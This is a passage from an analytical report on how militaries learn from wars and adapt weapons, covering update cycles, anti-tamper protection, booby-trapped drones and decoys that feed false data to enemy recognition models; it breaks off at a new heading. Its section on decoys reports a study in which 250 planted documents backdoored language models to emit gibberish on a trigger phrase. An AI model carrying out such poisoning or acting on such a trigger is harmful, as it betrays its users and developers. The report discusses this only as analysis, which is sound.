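The evidence from Iran is weaker. NDTV reported that Iran's Chinese HQ-9B air defence system had failed to stop American and Israeli strikes, and Fulcrum repeats the report but calls it unverified. Experts interviewed by Domino Theory said there was no evidence that Iran had used the system or even received it. Nobody has produced photographs of it in Iranian service, and neither the American nor the Israeli government has mentioned encountering it in combat. Unless better evidence appears, other countries can't use the reported failure to judge how well the HQ-9B works.

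A smaller Chinese weapon may have had more success. The Aviationist (2026) reports that American officials told NBC News a Chinese shoulder-fired missile might have hit an F-15E fighter that the United States lost over Iran. China's embassy in Washington had already denied supplying weapons to any party to the conflict.

### Exchange among Russia, China, Iran and North Korea

The Institute for the Study of War calls these four countries the "Adversary Entente" and follows what they learn from each other's wars. Some of this exchange is public. *Adversary Entente Task Force Update, July 2, 2025* (Shats, Mappes and colleagues, 2025) notes that on 25 June the Russian newspaper Izvestia collected experts' lessons from the 12-day war, and that China's state news agency published a summary two days later.

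The table lists less public exchanges, from Shats and colleagues, Campa and colleagues, 38 North, the sanctions monitoring team and War on the Rocks.

| From | To | What | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | China | Training on countering Western weapons, planned for about 600 people in 2025 | One anonymous Ukrainian intelligence source |
| Russia | Iran | Ways to jam and spoof GPS | Institute's assessment that this is likely |
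| Russia | Iran | Upgraded versions of drones that Iran first supplied | War on the Rocks analysis |
| Russia | North Korea | Jammers, air defences and knowledge of how to use them | One member of the sanctions monitoring team |
| North Korea | Russia | Production methods for Iskander missiles | 38 North considers a Ukrainian claim plausible |

A country that supplies weapons to a war can learn from how they are adapted there. Iran gave Russia the Shahed, and Russia adapted it over years of Ukrainian jamming and interception. Upgraded drones have since gone back to Iran, which can now benefit from changes it didn't have to test itself.

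Cooperation between Russia, China, Iran and North Korea has clear limits. Russia gave Iran little help in the 12-day war, and Shats and colleagues thought China was unlikely to sell Iran the fighters it reportedly wanted. CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid* argues that Russia's rigid institutions keep it from making full use of what its partners provide. *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), from the US Army's T2COM, says that China, Iran and North Korea are learning from AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine, especially about drone swarms and reconnaissance. Countries can learn from how others use AI without sharing the data behind it, and there is no public evidence that these four pool training data.

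### Could China learn the wrong lessons?

China last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam. *US experience fighting Iran offers lessons for China, experts say* (Lendon, Zhuang and Chang) reports warnings from several experts that China could misread its own strengths or take too narrow a view of the war with Iran. Drew Thompson, a researcher in Singapore, says that American pilots in the Korean War did better in inferior aircraft because many had fought in the Second World War. China can copy a tactic from Iran and still lack crews who can adjust when it fails.

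Carice Witte, who heads the research organisation SIGNAL Group, told The Jerusalem Post that Chinese analysts have already drawn at least one wrong conclusion. After June 2025 they decided that President Trump would use force only when he could win quickly. The American capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026 seemed to confirm this, but the United States then kept fighting Iran despite casualties.

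The PLA's researchers may be making a similar mistake. Breaking Defense finds that most of their lessons support ideas they held before the war. Those ideas may be right, but people looking for confirmation can find it in almost any war. Iran is also a poor stand-in for China. China has far stronger air defences and a large modern air force, so the United States would probably fight it differently.

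American forces are changing too. They began strengthening aircraft shelters after losing a radar plane in the war with Iran, and Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, wants to fill the Taiwan Strait with thousands of drones if China attacks. After Iranian weapons got past American defences, Fu Qianshao, a former Chinese air force colonel, told CNN that China should look for the weaknesses in its own.

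## How fast do the feedback loops run, and what sets their speed?

Knowledge of an enemy weapon is useful only until the enemy changes the weapon. In Ukraine, changing a drone or a radio can take a few weeks. Copying a weapon usually takes years. Most published figures on the speed of these changes are for drones, radios and radars, and hardly any are for trained AI models.

### Four loops

In the most familiar loop, one side finds a countermeasure and the other responds to it. Ukraine uses cheap interceptor drones against Russia's Shaheds, and Russia has fitted some Shaheds with a rear jammer to disrupt the interceptors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. Each side adapts to reduce its losses, and a small change is often enough. Some responses don't need a laboratory. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian radio links that show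 when someone is jamming them and can switch channels automatically.

Militaries also have to retrain their recognition models, because the enemy keeps altering the equipment the models were trained to recognize. The speed of this loop depends on how quickly soldiers film the altered equipment and people label the footage.

How fast a military can copy a weapon depends mainly on industry. Soviet engineers took about two years to copy even the simple Sidewinder missile. Buying a weapon is much faster. According to CSIS, Russian officials reportedly inspected Iranian drones on 8 June 2022, and Iran began the first delivery on 5 August. Also in August, Russia reportedly flew captured Javelin, Stinger and NLAW missiles to Iran for reverse engineering. If Iran has copied any of them, it took far longer to do so than to deliver the drones.

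Deception gives the enemy false data to learn from. A crew that builds a decoy tank hopes the enemy will waste a drone on it and perhaps label it as a real tank in training data. The enemy learns to recognise the decoys, and the crew builds better ones. This loop can run only as fast as the deceived side discovers its mistakes. Footage of a burning decoy may reveal plywood within minutes, but a false label could go unnoticed until the retrained model starts to fail. Nobody appears to have published how long either kind of mistake takes to discover.

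### What the reported speeds measure

Patt estimates that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing, and that a new weapon is most effective for about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. Kyiv Post took both figures from The New York Times. The two figures are compatible, since a countermeasure can appear within two weeks and take months to spread along the front.

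The table also includes figures from The Strategist, an Australian policy site, and from two CEPA articles. One of the CEPA articles cites Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA.

| What the figure describes | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A new weapon at its peak | About 2 weeks | Patt, in Kyiv Post |
| A radio before reprogramming or replacement | About 3 months | Patt, in Kyiv Post |
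| New battlefield technology in service, 2022 | About 7 months | The Strategist |
| The same, 2023 | 5 to 6 months | The Strategist |
| The same, 2024 | 3 to 4 months | The Strategist |
| The same, early 2025 | 4 to 6 weeks | The Strategist |
| Cycle of new drones and defences against them | 2 weeks to 3 months | Bendett, in CEPA |
| Innovation cycle at the front, 2026 | Months, sometimes weeks | CEPA |

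The Strategist's figures fall about sixfold in three years, but they measure how long a technology stays in service before something replaces it. An army may replace a drone because its own engineers have built a better one, even if the enemy never countered the old one. The figure for 2022 may also be too low, because a technology introduced when the full-scale invasion began that February could have been in service for at most ten months by the end of the year.

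It is unclear whether the loops have kept getting faster. The Australian Army Research Centre, drawing on interviews from 2024 to mid-2026, finds that uncrewed systems have accelerated adaptation. But CEPA describes a pace of "months, or sometimes weeks", which is no faster than the pace Patt described two years earlier.

Guided weapons from abroad take longer to fix than drones built near the front. Ukraine received improved JDAM kits about three months after it first used the bombs. Defense One (2023) reports that Russia modified its jamming after an American fix, and that the United States had to find another fix. Aguto, an American general, told the outlet that adversaries respond within "weeks or months" of the United States using something in battle.

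### What frequent updates are worth

A simple illustration shows how much the timing of updates could matter. Excalibur's reported hit rate fell from 55% to 6% in seven months. Suppose that the fall was exponential, so that the shell lost the same proportion of its remaining effectiveness every month:

hit rate after t months = 55% × e^(−kt), with k = ln(55 ÷ 6) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.32

The hit rate then halves every ln 2 ÷ k ≈ 2.2 months. Suppose also that the manufacturer issues an update every T months, and that each update restores the full 55%. The average hit rate is

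55% × (1 − e^(−kT)) ÷ (kT)

| Time between updates | Average hit rate | Hit rate just before an update |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 53% | 51% |
| One month | 47% | 40% |
| Three months | 36% | 21% |
| Six months | 25% | 8% |
| One year | 14% | 1% |

Moving from yearly to quarterly updates raises the average by about 21 percentage points, but moving from monthly to weekly raises it by only 6. An army that updates a weapon once a year therefore has much more to gain from speeding up than one that already updates it monthly.

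Real weapons won't follow this curve closely. A hit rate may stay high until jammers arrive and then collapse within days. Updates may also become less effective over time. If each monthly update restored the hit rate to only 90% of its previous peak, the peak would be about 16% after a year.

How long each update takes to prepare matters as well as how often updates appear. A company that works on several updates at once can release one every month even if each takes three months to prepare, but each release would correct a problem that was three months old.

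### Why retraining may never settle

An update to a trained model can be out of date by the time it is deployed because the enemy responds to the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses a general version of this problem, calling a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it concerns. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Similarly, if a drone's detector finds bare tanks well, crews have a reason to cover them, and the next detector will have to detect covered tanks.

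Their rule for retraining is

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the weights of version t, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on one example. D(θₜ) is the data that appear once version t is in use. Developers field a model, collect the data the enemy then presents, and choose the weights that would have worked best on those data.

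Perdomo and colleagues prove that the versions settle on a single stable model if the loss is smooth, curves upwards everywhere, and

ε < γ ÷ β

Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ, so the versions converge if this is below 1. Here ε is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the weights, and β measures how much a small change in the data affects the slope of the loss, which determines how developers adjust the weights. The loss rises more steeply on either side of the best weights when γ is large, which keeps the next version from moving far.

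A toy model has a single weight θ, its estimate of the share of enemy tanks with cages. Each tank counts as 1 if it has a cage and 0 if not, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and θ. Retraining sets θ to the share of caged tanks in the latest footage. For this loss, γ and β both equal 2, so successive versions of the model settle on a stable θ if ε is below 1.

Suppose the crews respond mildly, and the share of their tanks with cages next time is 0.8 − 0.5θ, so ε is 0.5. Starting from 0, successive versions have a θ of 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, and they settle near 0.53. If the crews instead respond three times as strongly, the share is 1.3 − 1.5θ, kept between 0 and 1. Starting from 0, θ then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, so each version fits the old footage perfectly but is completely wrong about the tanks it meets.

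Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the data flip as soon as the model's parameter, θ, crosses one half. Retraining produces a loss of 1 every time, whereas a model that stayed at one half would have a loss of 0.25. For tanks, this suggests training on many pictures both with and without cages, even if one kind is missing from the latest footage.

An enemy could break the condition in several ways. In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, loan applicants alter their details to get a better score, and ε is larger when the alterations are easier to make. Netting and paint are cheap, so ε could be large for camouflage. Unlike applicants, who only want a loan, an enemy wants the model to fail and can search for the change that does the most damage. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction assumes a smooth response to the model, whereas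 other approaches start from what the people adapting want. But a commander who discovers a blind spot may order new camouflage for a whole army, even if the model has changed only slightly.

The theory also requires that the same model always produces the same data, which wouldn't hold for an enemy who learns from one month to the next. It requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere too, which neural networks don't normally have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) deals with part of this problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. That fits a war better, since an enemy usually sees only what a drone does. But a sudden or very strong response from the enemy could still keep successive versions of the model from settling.

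The Go experiments with KataGo came closest to testing this. Each retrained defender beat the previous attack and then lost many games to a new one. The evidence for military models is thinner. Russian crews probably added cages mainly to keep drones away from the armour, whether a person or a model was steering them. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect changes in data that a model itself caused. An army could look for such changes by flying old and new models over similar parts of the front and comparing how the enemy's vehicles changed in each.

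### Software updates in the Red Sea

The update cycle runs from noticing that a system has lost effectiveness to fielding a corrected version. Its six steps are collecting data, diagnosing the problem, correcting it, testing the correction, approving it and distributing it. The US Navy has described its cycle in unusual detail since October 2023, when the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea. Many of the American ships there use Aegis, a combat system that links radar, software and weapons.

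In TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*, Admiral James Kilby recalls that as a young officer he mailed Aegis tapes to analysts and waited months for the results. The first analysis of a Red Sea engagement took about 40 days. By January 2025, ships were transmitting their recordings after a battle, and analysts in Dahlgren, Virginia, were working around the clock to reply within 48 hours. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the navy's surface forces, describes the change in *Status of the Force Address as delivered* (2025). Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that the navy had used this process 55 times in 15 months, or about once every eight days.

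The 48 hours cover only collection and diagnosis. Crews can act on some findings at once by changing their settings or tactics. The destroyer Stockdale did so at least three times in the six to nine hours before it came under attack in November 2024, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025).

New software took longer. In March 2024, five months after the first engagement, Navy Times (2024) reported that the navy had fielded Aegis updates based on data from the fighting. The navy had set up a faster route for small changes several years earlier, so that they would not have to wait for the next major upgrade. A carrier strike group tested the Aegis updates before ships in the region received them. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks said the updates had significantly increased capability but gave no details for security reasons.

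In a sponsored article, Lockheed Martin (2025), which develops Aegis, says that it and the navy took days to go from a request to a certified update, and that crews installed Aegis updates themselves over the air. The article describes small changes, so it doesn't show how long a major correction would take.

### Threat libraries in American aircraft

A modern fighter identifies radars by comparing their signals with a library of known transmitters. The F-35's library is part of its mission data files, which also help program its electronic warfare equipment. The US military used to update such files only once or twice a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, expected a new set of F-35 files begun in summer 2017 to take 12 to 15 months, and blamed cumbersome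 software tools and outdated hardware.

The work has since become faster. In October 2024 the navy said a squadron had halved the time it takes to produce files for the Marine Corps' F-35s, and had "cut days off our timeline". If halving the time saved only days, production had taken days or weeks, so this figure probably covers just one step of the cycle. In Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025), Colonel Larry Fenner, who commands the wing, says it has also halved the time it takes to reprogram waveforms in some cases.

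The U.S. Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026) sets a target of 24 hours for programmers to release an emergency change to an aircraft's electronic warfare systems, and 72 hours for an urgent one. Both periods begin only once someone has validated the need for a change, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a new signal. For routine changes, one fighter wing in South Korea allows itself 120 days after the notice appears to update all its equipment. That deadline covers older systems such as radar warning receivers and jamming pods.

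| Step | US Navy ships in the Red Sea | US Air Force electronic warfare systems |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Ships transmit recordings after a battle | Intelligence agencies and aircraft supply signals |
| Diagnosis | First findings within 48 hours | No general limit |
| Correction | Small changes don't wait for major upgrades | Release within 24 hours (emergency) or 72 hours (urgent) of validation |
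| Testing | A strike group tries the change first | Laboratory tests, and flight tests if necessary |
| Approval | The navy certifies the update | A major command authorises it, then a commander decides whether to load it |
| Distribution | Over the air, though specialists sometimes fly out to help | Secure network; one wing allows 120 days for routine changes |

Writing a correction may be one of the shorter steps. Programmers have 24 hours to write an emergency correction, and installing a routine one can take far longer than that. At the rate in the Excalibur illustration, a hit rate of 55% would fall to 16% in 120 days. Enemy radars seldom change that quickly in peacetime, but they might in a war.

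### Does testing slow the loop?

The history of the F-35's core software, which is separate from its threat libraries, suggests that faults can cause more delay than the tests that find them. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, two versions each took 13 months from first test flight to fielding. The next was still unfinished after more than 45 months. Developers had planned three iterations but needed at least 13. In the year to September 2025, testers filed 17 deficiency reports, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. Without the tests, pilots might have discovered these faults in combat.

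Retrained AI models need similar checks, because a detector that has just learned to recognise caged tanks may have become worse at finding bare ones. Developers have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones, so the number of tests grows with every update.

Whether a test is worth the delay depends on how likely a serious fault is. Suppose the old version of a weapon hits 40% of the time and the new one 55%. If developers test the new version for half a month, fix any fault and then field it, the weapon's average hit rate for the month is 47.5%. If they field it at once, the average is 55%, unless a fault makes the weapon useless for the whole month. Skipping the test gives a better average if the chance of such a fault is below about 14%.

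That calculation leaves out accidents. An update that made a ship more likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile could do far more harm than a few missed drones. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea, though early accounts didn't give a cause or link it to a software update.

The US Air Force varies its tests of threat data according to urgency. Before sending out routine and urgent data, it checks them with the equipment that loads them onto aircraft. In an emergency it sends the data before this check, though its instructions still require a laboratory test. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a risk matrix that helps programmers tell commanders how much risk a rushed file carries. A squadron tried the matrix at exercises in 2022 and 2023.

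Some of the delay comes from waiting for test equipment. DOT&E says F-35 testers generally need 12 aircraft to have eight ready for a trial, and they don't have enough. McLane wants more test sites on land because trials at sea take up working warships' time. Another solution is the Aegis Virtual Twin, an onboard copy of the ship's combat system that receives the ship's real sensor data. It can run new code while the ship keeps fighting with the old code. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American lobby group, says this cuts the time for updates from weeks or months to days or hours, but adds that it is unknown how much ships used it in the Red Sea.

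### Can AI shorten the cycle?

AI could help most with diagnosis. Engineers look through recordings from F-35s for signals that have changed, and automating this search was Fenner's top priority in December 2024. He had seen promising tools at a trade show but was "not sold yet". He also wanted software that would spot unfamiliar signals and report them before the aircraft landed.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much AI has shortened a military update cycle, whether by analysing signals or captured software. Kasapoglu (2026) of the Hudson Institute argues that AI-augmented battle networks are central to how the war in Ukraine has changed. Such networks can speed up attacks without necessarily speeding up updates. AI may well be speeding up secret work on captured code. Russian engineers took about seven months to get from a captured Hornet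 drone without usable software to claiming they had cracked it, and an AI that could read the machine code might have saved them much of that time.

Even a very capable AI would shorten only some of the steps. A hypothetical update might take 50 days: two for collection, ten for diagnosis, five for correction, 20 for testing, five for approval and eight for distribution. If AI made diagnosis and correction ten times faster, the update would still take 36.5 days. If each update began once the previous one had been distributed, the average hit rate in the Excalibur illustration would rise only from 43% to 46%. To gain much more, the army would also have to speed up testing and distribution.

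The enemy can also use AI to diagnose problems faster. If both sides do, each update will restore a weapon sooner but also stop working sooner, and the advantage may go to whichever side can test and distribute changes more quickly.

### Institutions that slow things down

Russia's military learns slowly partly because it discourages people from reporting problems. CSIS says that fear of exposing the realities of the war discourages honest analysis, and that decision-making is so centralised that few people outside the presidential administration can propose reforms. Russian forces depended for years on unauthorised use of Starlink, the American satellite internet service. Analysts had long pointed out the danger, but when SpaceX cut off access in February 2026, Russia had no adequate replacement. In March it launched 16 satellites for its own network, against a target of 156 by the end of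 the year.

Russia can move quickly when a change fits its existing organisation, which may be why it has been better at improving and mass-producing a drone than at changing how its units communicate. It localised nearly 90% of its production of Shahed-type drones and completed a contract for 6,000 ahead of schedule.

Ukraine lets volunteers and front-line units develop much of their own equipment, but it also has delays. Lyuba Shipovich, head of the Ukrainian non-profit Dignitas, told The Strategist that certifying a mobile drone-repair workshop took nine months. At the pace Ukraine reported in early 2025, six successive technologies could have entered and left use in that time. Ukraine has since changed some rules. A law of March 2025 allows the state to transfer defence designs to private companies for production, according to CEPA, and a programme launched that year lets foreign developers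 test equipment in near-combat conditions and get feedback directly from the soldiers who use it.

American procurement causes delays too. In 2020 DOT&E found that the Pentagon had budgeted for some of the tools the F-35 reprogramming laboratory needed, but too late to support aircraft already in service. If Fenner had found an AI tool he liked for his wing, he could only have recommended it, because he has no authority over purchases. A Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that bureaucracy in Kyiv and Washington had delayed fixes for satellite-guided weapons that had begun to miss in Ukraine.

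## How can a fielded system be protected from being studied?

An army that can't update its weapons quickly can try to slow the enemy's study of them. It can make captured equipment harder to analyze, reveal less while the equipment is in use, or give the enemy false data to collect. Each method has drawbacks, and for a cheap drone they often outweigh the benefit of protection.

### Locking captured equipment

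Encryption scrambles a drone's stored software, pictures and model weights so that nobody can read them without a key. The hard part is deciding where to keep the key, because a drone that flies without a radio link has to unlock its own memory and so has to carry the key. Designers can put the key in a chip that erases it when someone opens the casing, or in memory that goes blank when the power fails. Erasing a short key takes an instant, while overwriting a whole drive takes much longer and may not finish after a crash.

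Crews then have to load keys before launch, and repair workshops can't simply swap a circuit board. A hard knock in transport might also trigger the erasure. If that happens to 2% of the drones, the army can't use them until someone reloads them.

Erasure can also destroy the owner's evidence. If a reconnaissance drone crashes on friendly ground and wipes itself, engineers can't find out why it crashed. They can partly avoid this by having the drone encrypt its flight log with a key that can't decrypt it, and keeping the decryption key at base. This does little for attack drones, most of which end up on the enemy's side of the front.

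The surest way to keep a model out of enemy hands is to leave it off the weapon. An army could run its best model on a server in the rear and give each drone a smaller one, trained for a single mission. The Molniya drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia carried a list of the kinds of object it could recognise, and Ukraine would have learned less about Russia's plans from a shorter list. But a drone that relies on a server needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and a small model may be less accurate.

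### The American anti-tamper policy

Anti-tamper measures are design features that stop or slow the extraction of secrets from captured equipment. Under the US Department of Defense directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015, last amended December 2020), they are meant to impede the development of countermeasures, the unintended transfer of technology and the alteration of a system. Officials set the level of protection according to how much damage a leak would do and how exposed the system is likely to be. The policy covers urgent wartime programmes and exports as well as ordinary purchases. The secretary of the Air Force runs it for all the services, and people outside each programme must test the protection.

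Public figures on the cost of anti-tamper protection are old. They come from a 2004 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, titled *DOD Needs to Better Support Program Managers' Implementation of Anti-Tamper Protection*. The report doesn't name the weapons the figures refer to.

| Programme | Cost of protection | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade of an existing system | $31 million, adding 10% to unit cost | One service might have to buy fewer |
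| Second programme | $56 million, or 10% more budget | Work waited for separate funding |
| Third programme | $12.5 million, plus an estimated $3,372 per unit | Contributed to a six-month delay |
| Fourth programme | $87 million for two technologies | Could take five years; half the money was for tests |

Some protective measures damaged the equipment. One programme covered its electronics with a coating that made the system malfunction, and a replacement coating from a national laboratory melted key components. Basic encryption has become much easier since then, and many commercial processors, including Nvidia's Jetson Orin, now support it.

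Deciding what to protect was difficult too. One manager listed 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. In another case, two services used the same technology and only one protected it. The same problem could easily arise with trained models, because developers can copy a model onto several kinds of drone. If one kind is unencrypted, the enemy only has to capture that kind to get the model. A GAO follow-up still found a risk that some technologies would be underprotected.

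According to GAO, anti-tamper techniques delay the study of a weapon but don't prevent it. The delay is still useful if the owner changes the weapon before an enemy finishes studying it.

### Traps in captured drones

In April 2025 several outlets reported that Ukraine was putting malware in its drones to harm anyone who examined or reused them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Trojan horse drones expose Russian operators after capture* lists three effects: burning out a USB port, preventing anyone from reprogramming the drone, and letting Ukraine take over a reused drone and locate its new operator.

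All of this seems to rest on one social media video. SAN's *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* says the video appears to come from Russian sources, and the list of effects comes from a Reddit post that shared it. In a Forbes article reposted by JL (2025) as *Ukraine's "Trojan Horse" Drones Infect Kremlin Computers, Expose Russian Pilots*, Vikram Mittal calls the threats "relatively minor" because they affect only the drone or the computer connected to it. The blog's introduction to the repost goes much further and describes infected Russian computer systems. A burnt-out port is easy enough to cause, so the basic claim is plausible, but there is no public evidence of how many drones carried such software or how much it slowed anyone down.

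Mittal expects the main effect to be indirect, since Russian engineers would have to take precautions that slow their work. They could examine each drone on a cheap computer with no network connection, but they would lose some time and an occasional computer.

Reusing a captured drone has also become easier. *Ценный «Чернозем»* (Volkov and Gorbunov, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, describes a module that replaces a captured drone's control unit within minutes, without reprogramming. Malicious software in the old unit would no longer affect the drone, but anyone who wants to study that software still has to connect to the old unit.

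Russia has used explosives for a similar purpose. Khomenko reports in *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* that a Molniya drone shot down about 40 km from the front had a 75-gram block of TNT attached to its satellite terminal. The charge was meant to destroy the terminal if the main warhead failed. The warhead did fail, but Ukrainian engineers found the terminal and the charge and published photographs of both. Khomenko relies on a Telegram channel about bomb disposal. A charge like this adds little weight, but it endangers the launch crew and any civilian who finds it.

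### Giving away less in use

Encryption doesn't stop an enemy from watching a system or recording its radio signals. A drone that transmits no signals leaves the enemy none to record, but if it flies alone, its owner also gets no video for retraining.

Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable give the enemy no radio signal to intercept or jam, because the video travels down the cable to the operator, usually until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The spool adds weight and limits the drone's range, and the cable can snag.

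Larger forces can't operate without radio, so they try to control who transmits. Under US Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, units ask a central cell for authorisation to transmit. This also keeps them from interfering with each other, but having to ask first may delay a unit.

Varying a system's behaviour makes what the enemy can still observe less useful. In simulation, a radar could hide its objective by responding slightly below its best. A drone could similarly vary its route, height or angle of attack. Some of these choices will be less effective than the best one, so the owner gives up a few hits to make the drone harder to predict.

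### Several versions in one fleet

An army can also fly several versions of its software at once, so that a flaw in one doesn't affect every drone. This makes flaws harder to find. Suppose a flaw makes a drone miss 5% of the time. If every drone has the flaw, the enemy has to watch 59 attacks to have a 95% chance of seeing a miss it causes. If only a quarter of the drones have it and the enemy can't tell them apart, that number rises to 239.

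Fielding several versions of a system makes it less likely that the enemy will disable the whole fleet at once, though it doesn't necessarily reduce the average loss. Suppose the enemy has a 20% chance each month of finding a flaw that disables a given version. If the fleet uses a single version, the chance of losing the use of all of it is also 20%. With four versions that have unrelated flaws, the enemy has a 59% chance of disabling at least one, and the average loss is still a fifth of the fleet, but the chance of losing all four falls to 0.16%. An army that needs some of its drones to work every day would gain a lot from this.

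The flaws may well be related, though. The ring trick worked against several Go programs, including one with a quite different kind of network. An army would therefore need to vary the training data or the sensors, not just the code. It would also have to test, maintain and update four versions instead of one.

The Pentagon is getting some diversity in its drones for reasons other than protecting them from study. S2MARTS's *Drone Dominance Program* (2026), a request to manufacturers for small attack drones, describes plans to order from about five companies for each of two missions. The largest supplier would provide 8,000 of the 30,000 drones for a mission, or 27%. The stated aims are competition, lower prices and a larger supply chain, and the document doesn't require the companies to use different software.

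### Decoys and false training data

The false labels that decoys add to an enemy's training data do the most harm when they are concentrated on one kind of object. A detector trained on labelled frames learns to give an object a score of roughly

score ≈ frames labelled as a target ÷ all frames of objects that look the same

Suppose crews make real vehicles look abandoned, enemy analysts wrongly label 5,000 frames of them as wrecks, and the detector can't tell these vehicles from working ones. The detector's score for a working vehicle would stay at 99% for a common tank with 500,000 correctly labelled frames, but fall to 29% for a rare air defence radar with only 2,000, and a drone would probably ignore the radar. At a hundred useful frames per flight, 50 reconnaissance flights would supply the 5,000 false examples. The analysts might not notice the damage in testing, because test footage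 with the same wrong labels would make the detector look accurate.

Random mistakes are much less harmful because they partly cancel out. In a 2017 experiment, David Rolnick and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled pictures of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, and a network still recognised more than 90% of digits.

In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that they could poison a language model with 250 planted documents, making it produce gibberish whenever it met a certain phrase. The same number worked on models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The phrase was rare, so extra clean text did little to correct what the model had learned about it. The same could apply to a rare radar in a huge collection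 of tank pictures. But the researchers put their documents straight into the training data, whereas an army has to get the enemy to film a staged scene, believe it and choose it for training. No one has published a measurement of how much decoys have degraded a military recognition model.

Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is emerging as a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. A drone could, for instance, imitate a headquarters' radio traffic so that the enemy adds a false entry to its catalogue of signatures. In the same month, the Army issued a 46-page guide to how it intends to fight, which Peck (2026), in *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure*, summarises under the four aims in his title. Deception could help the Army disrupt the enemy's command and survive attacks, though it isn't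 one of the four aims.

Decoys work better when the enemy can't safely ignore them. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* (2025) describes a Russian decoy drone that resembles the Shahed and can carry a 15 kg warhead. Even if Ukraine trained a model to recognise it, crews would still have to decide whether to shoot it down, because it might be armed.

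Deception takes people and equipment away from other work, and a vehicle that has to look abandoned can't do much. An army also has to keep a record of its own decoys, or its analysts may add them to training data by mistake.

### Why cheap drones often go unprotected

The Pentagon's drone request sets prices of $3,500 and $4,500 per drone and doesn't mention anti-tamper protection. The Pentagon is interested in automated target recognition, so some of these drones may carry a trained model that the enemy could recover. GAO reported a protection cost of $3,372 per unit, which would nearly double the price of the cheaper drone. Protecting a small drone should cost much less, but any money spent on it would otherwise buy more drones.

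Russia left the Molniya's AI software unencrypted, as Katola notes in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026), although encrypting it would have required little or no extra hardware. Perhaps the developers were in a hurry, or expected to replace the software before Ukraine could make use of it.

How much protection helps depends on how often the owner replaces the software. Suppose the enemy captures a drone on the day a new version enters service, protection increases the time needed to find and exploit a flaw from one month to four, and the next version removes the flaw. If that version arrives after two months, protection prevents the enemy from exploiting the flaw at all, but if it arrives after a year, the enemy still has eight months to exploit it.

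| Time between versions | Time the enemy can exploit the flaw, without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | None |
| 1 month | None | None |

In this example, protection greatly benefits an army that replaces its software every three months but does nothing for one that replaces it every month. The Pentagon's programme is moving towards quick replacement. S2MARTS says a later phase will help companies adapt their drones in weeks instead of months, and that companies with a fixed product plan will struggle to compete.

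Russia's long-range drones show how well replacing parts quickly can work even when the enemy studies the wrecks. Laichter (2026), in *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, describes Ukrainian researchers with a device for navigating by the Earth's magnetic field, which they had found in a Russian drone a week or two earlier. The researchers identify new parts quickly, but Ukraine struggles to update its countermeasures as fast as the drones change.

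Replacement fails if the new version keeps the old weakness, as successive versions of KataGo did. The enemy also keeps any design it has already copied. Replacement is hardly possible for a system like Patriot, whose interceptors take years to redesign. Protection is worth much more for such weapons, and adding a few thousand dollars of it to an interceptor that costs millions barely changes the price.

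## When is it better to keep a capability unused?

Encryption and quick updates limit what an enemy can learn from a weapon in use. An army can go further and leave the weapon unused until a battle is important enough to justify exposing it. Until then, the army goes without the weapon's benefits. Waiting is also risky because the enemy may happen to fix the weakness the weapon exploits before the army uses the weapon.

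### Modes kept for wartime

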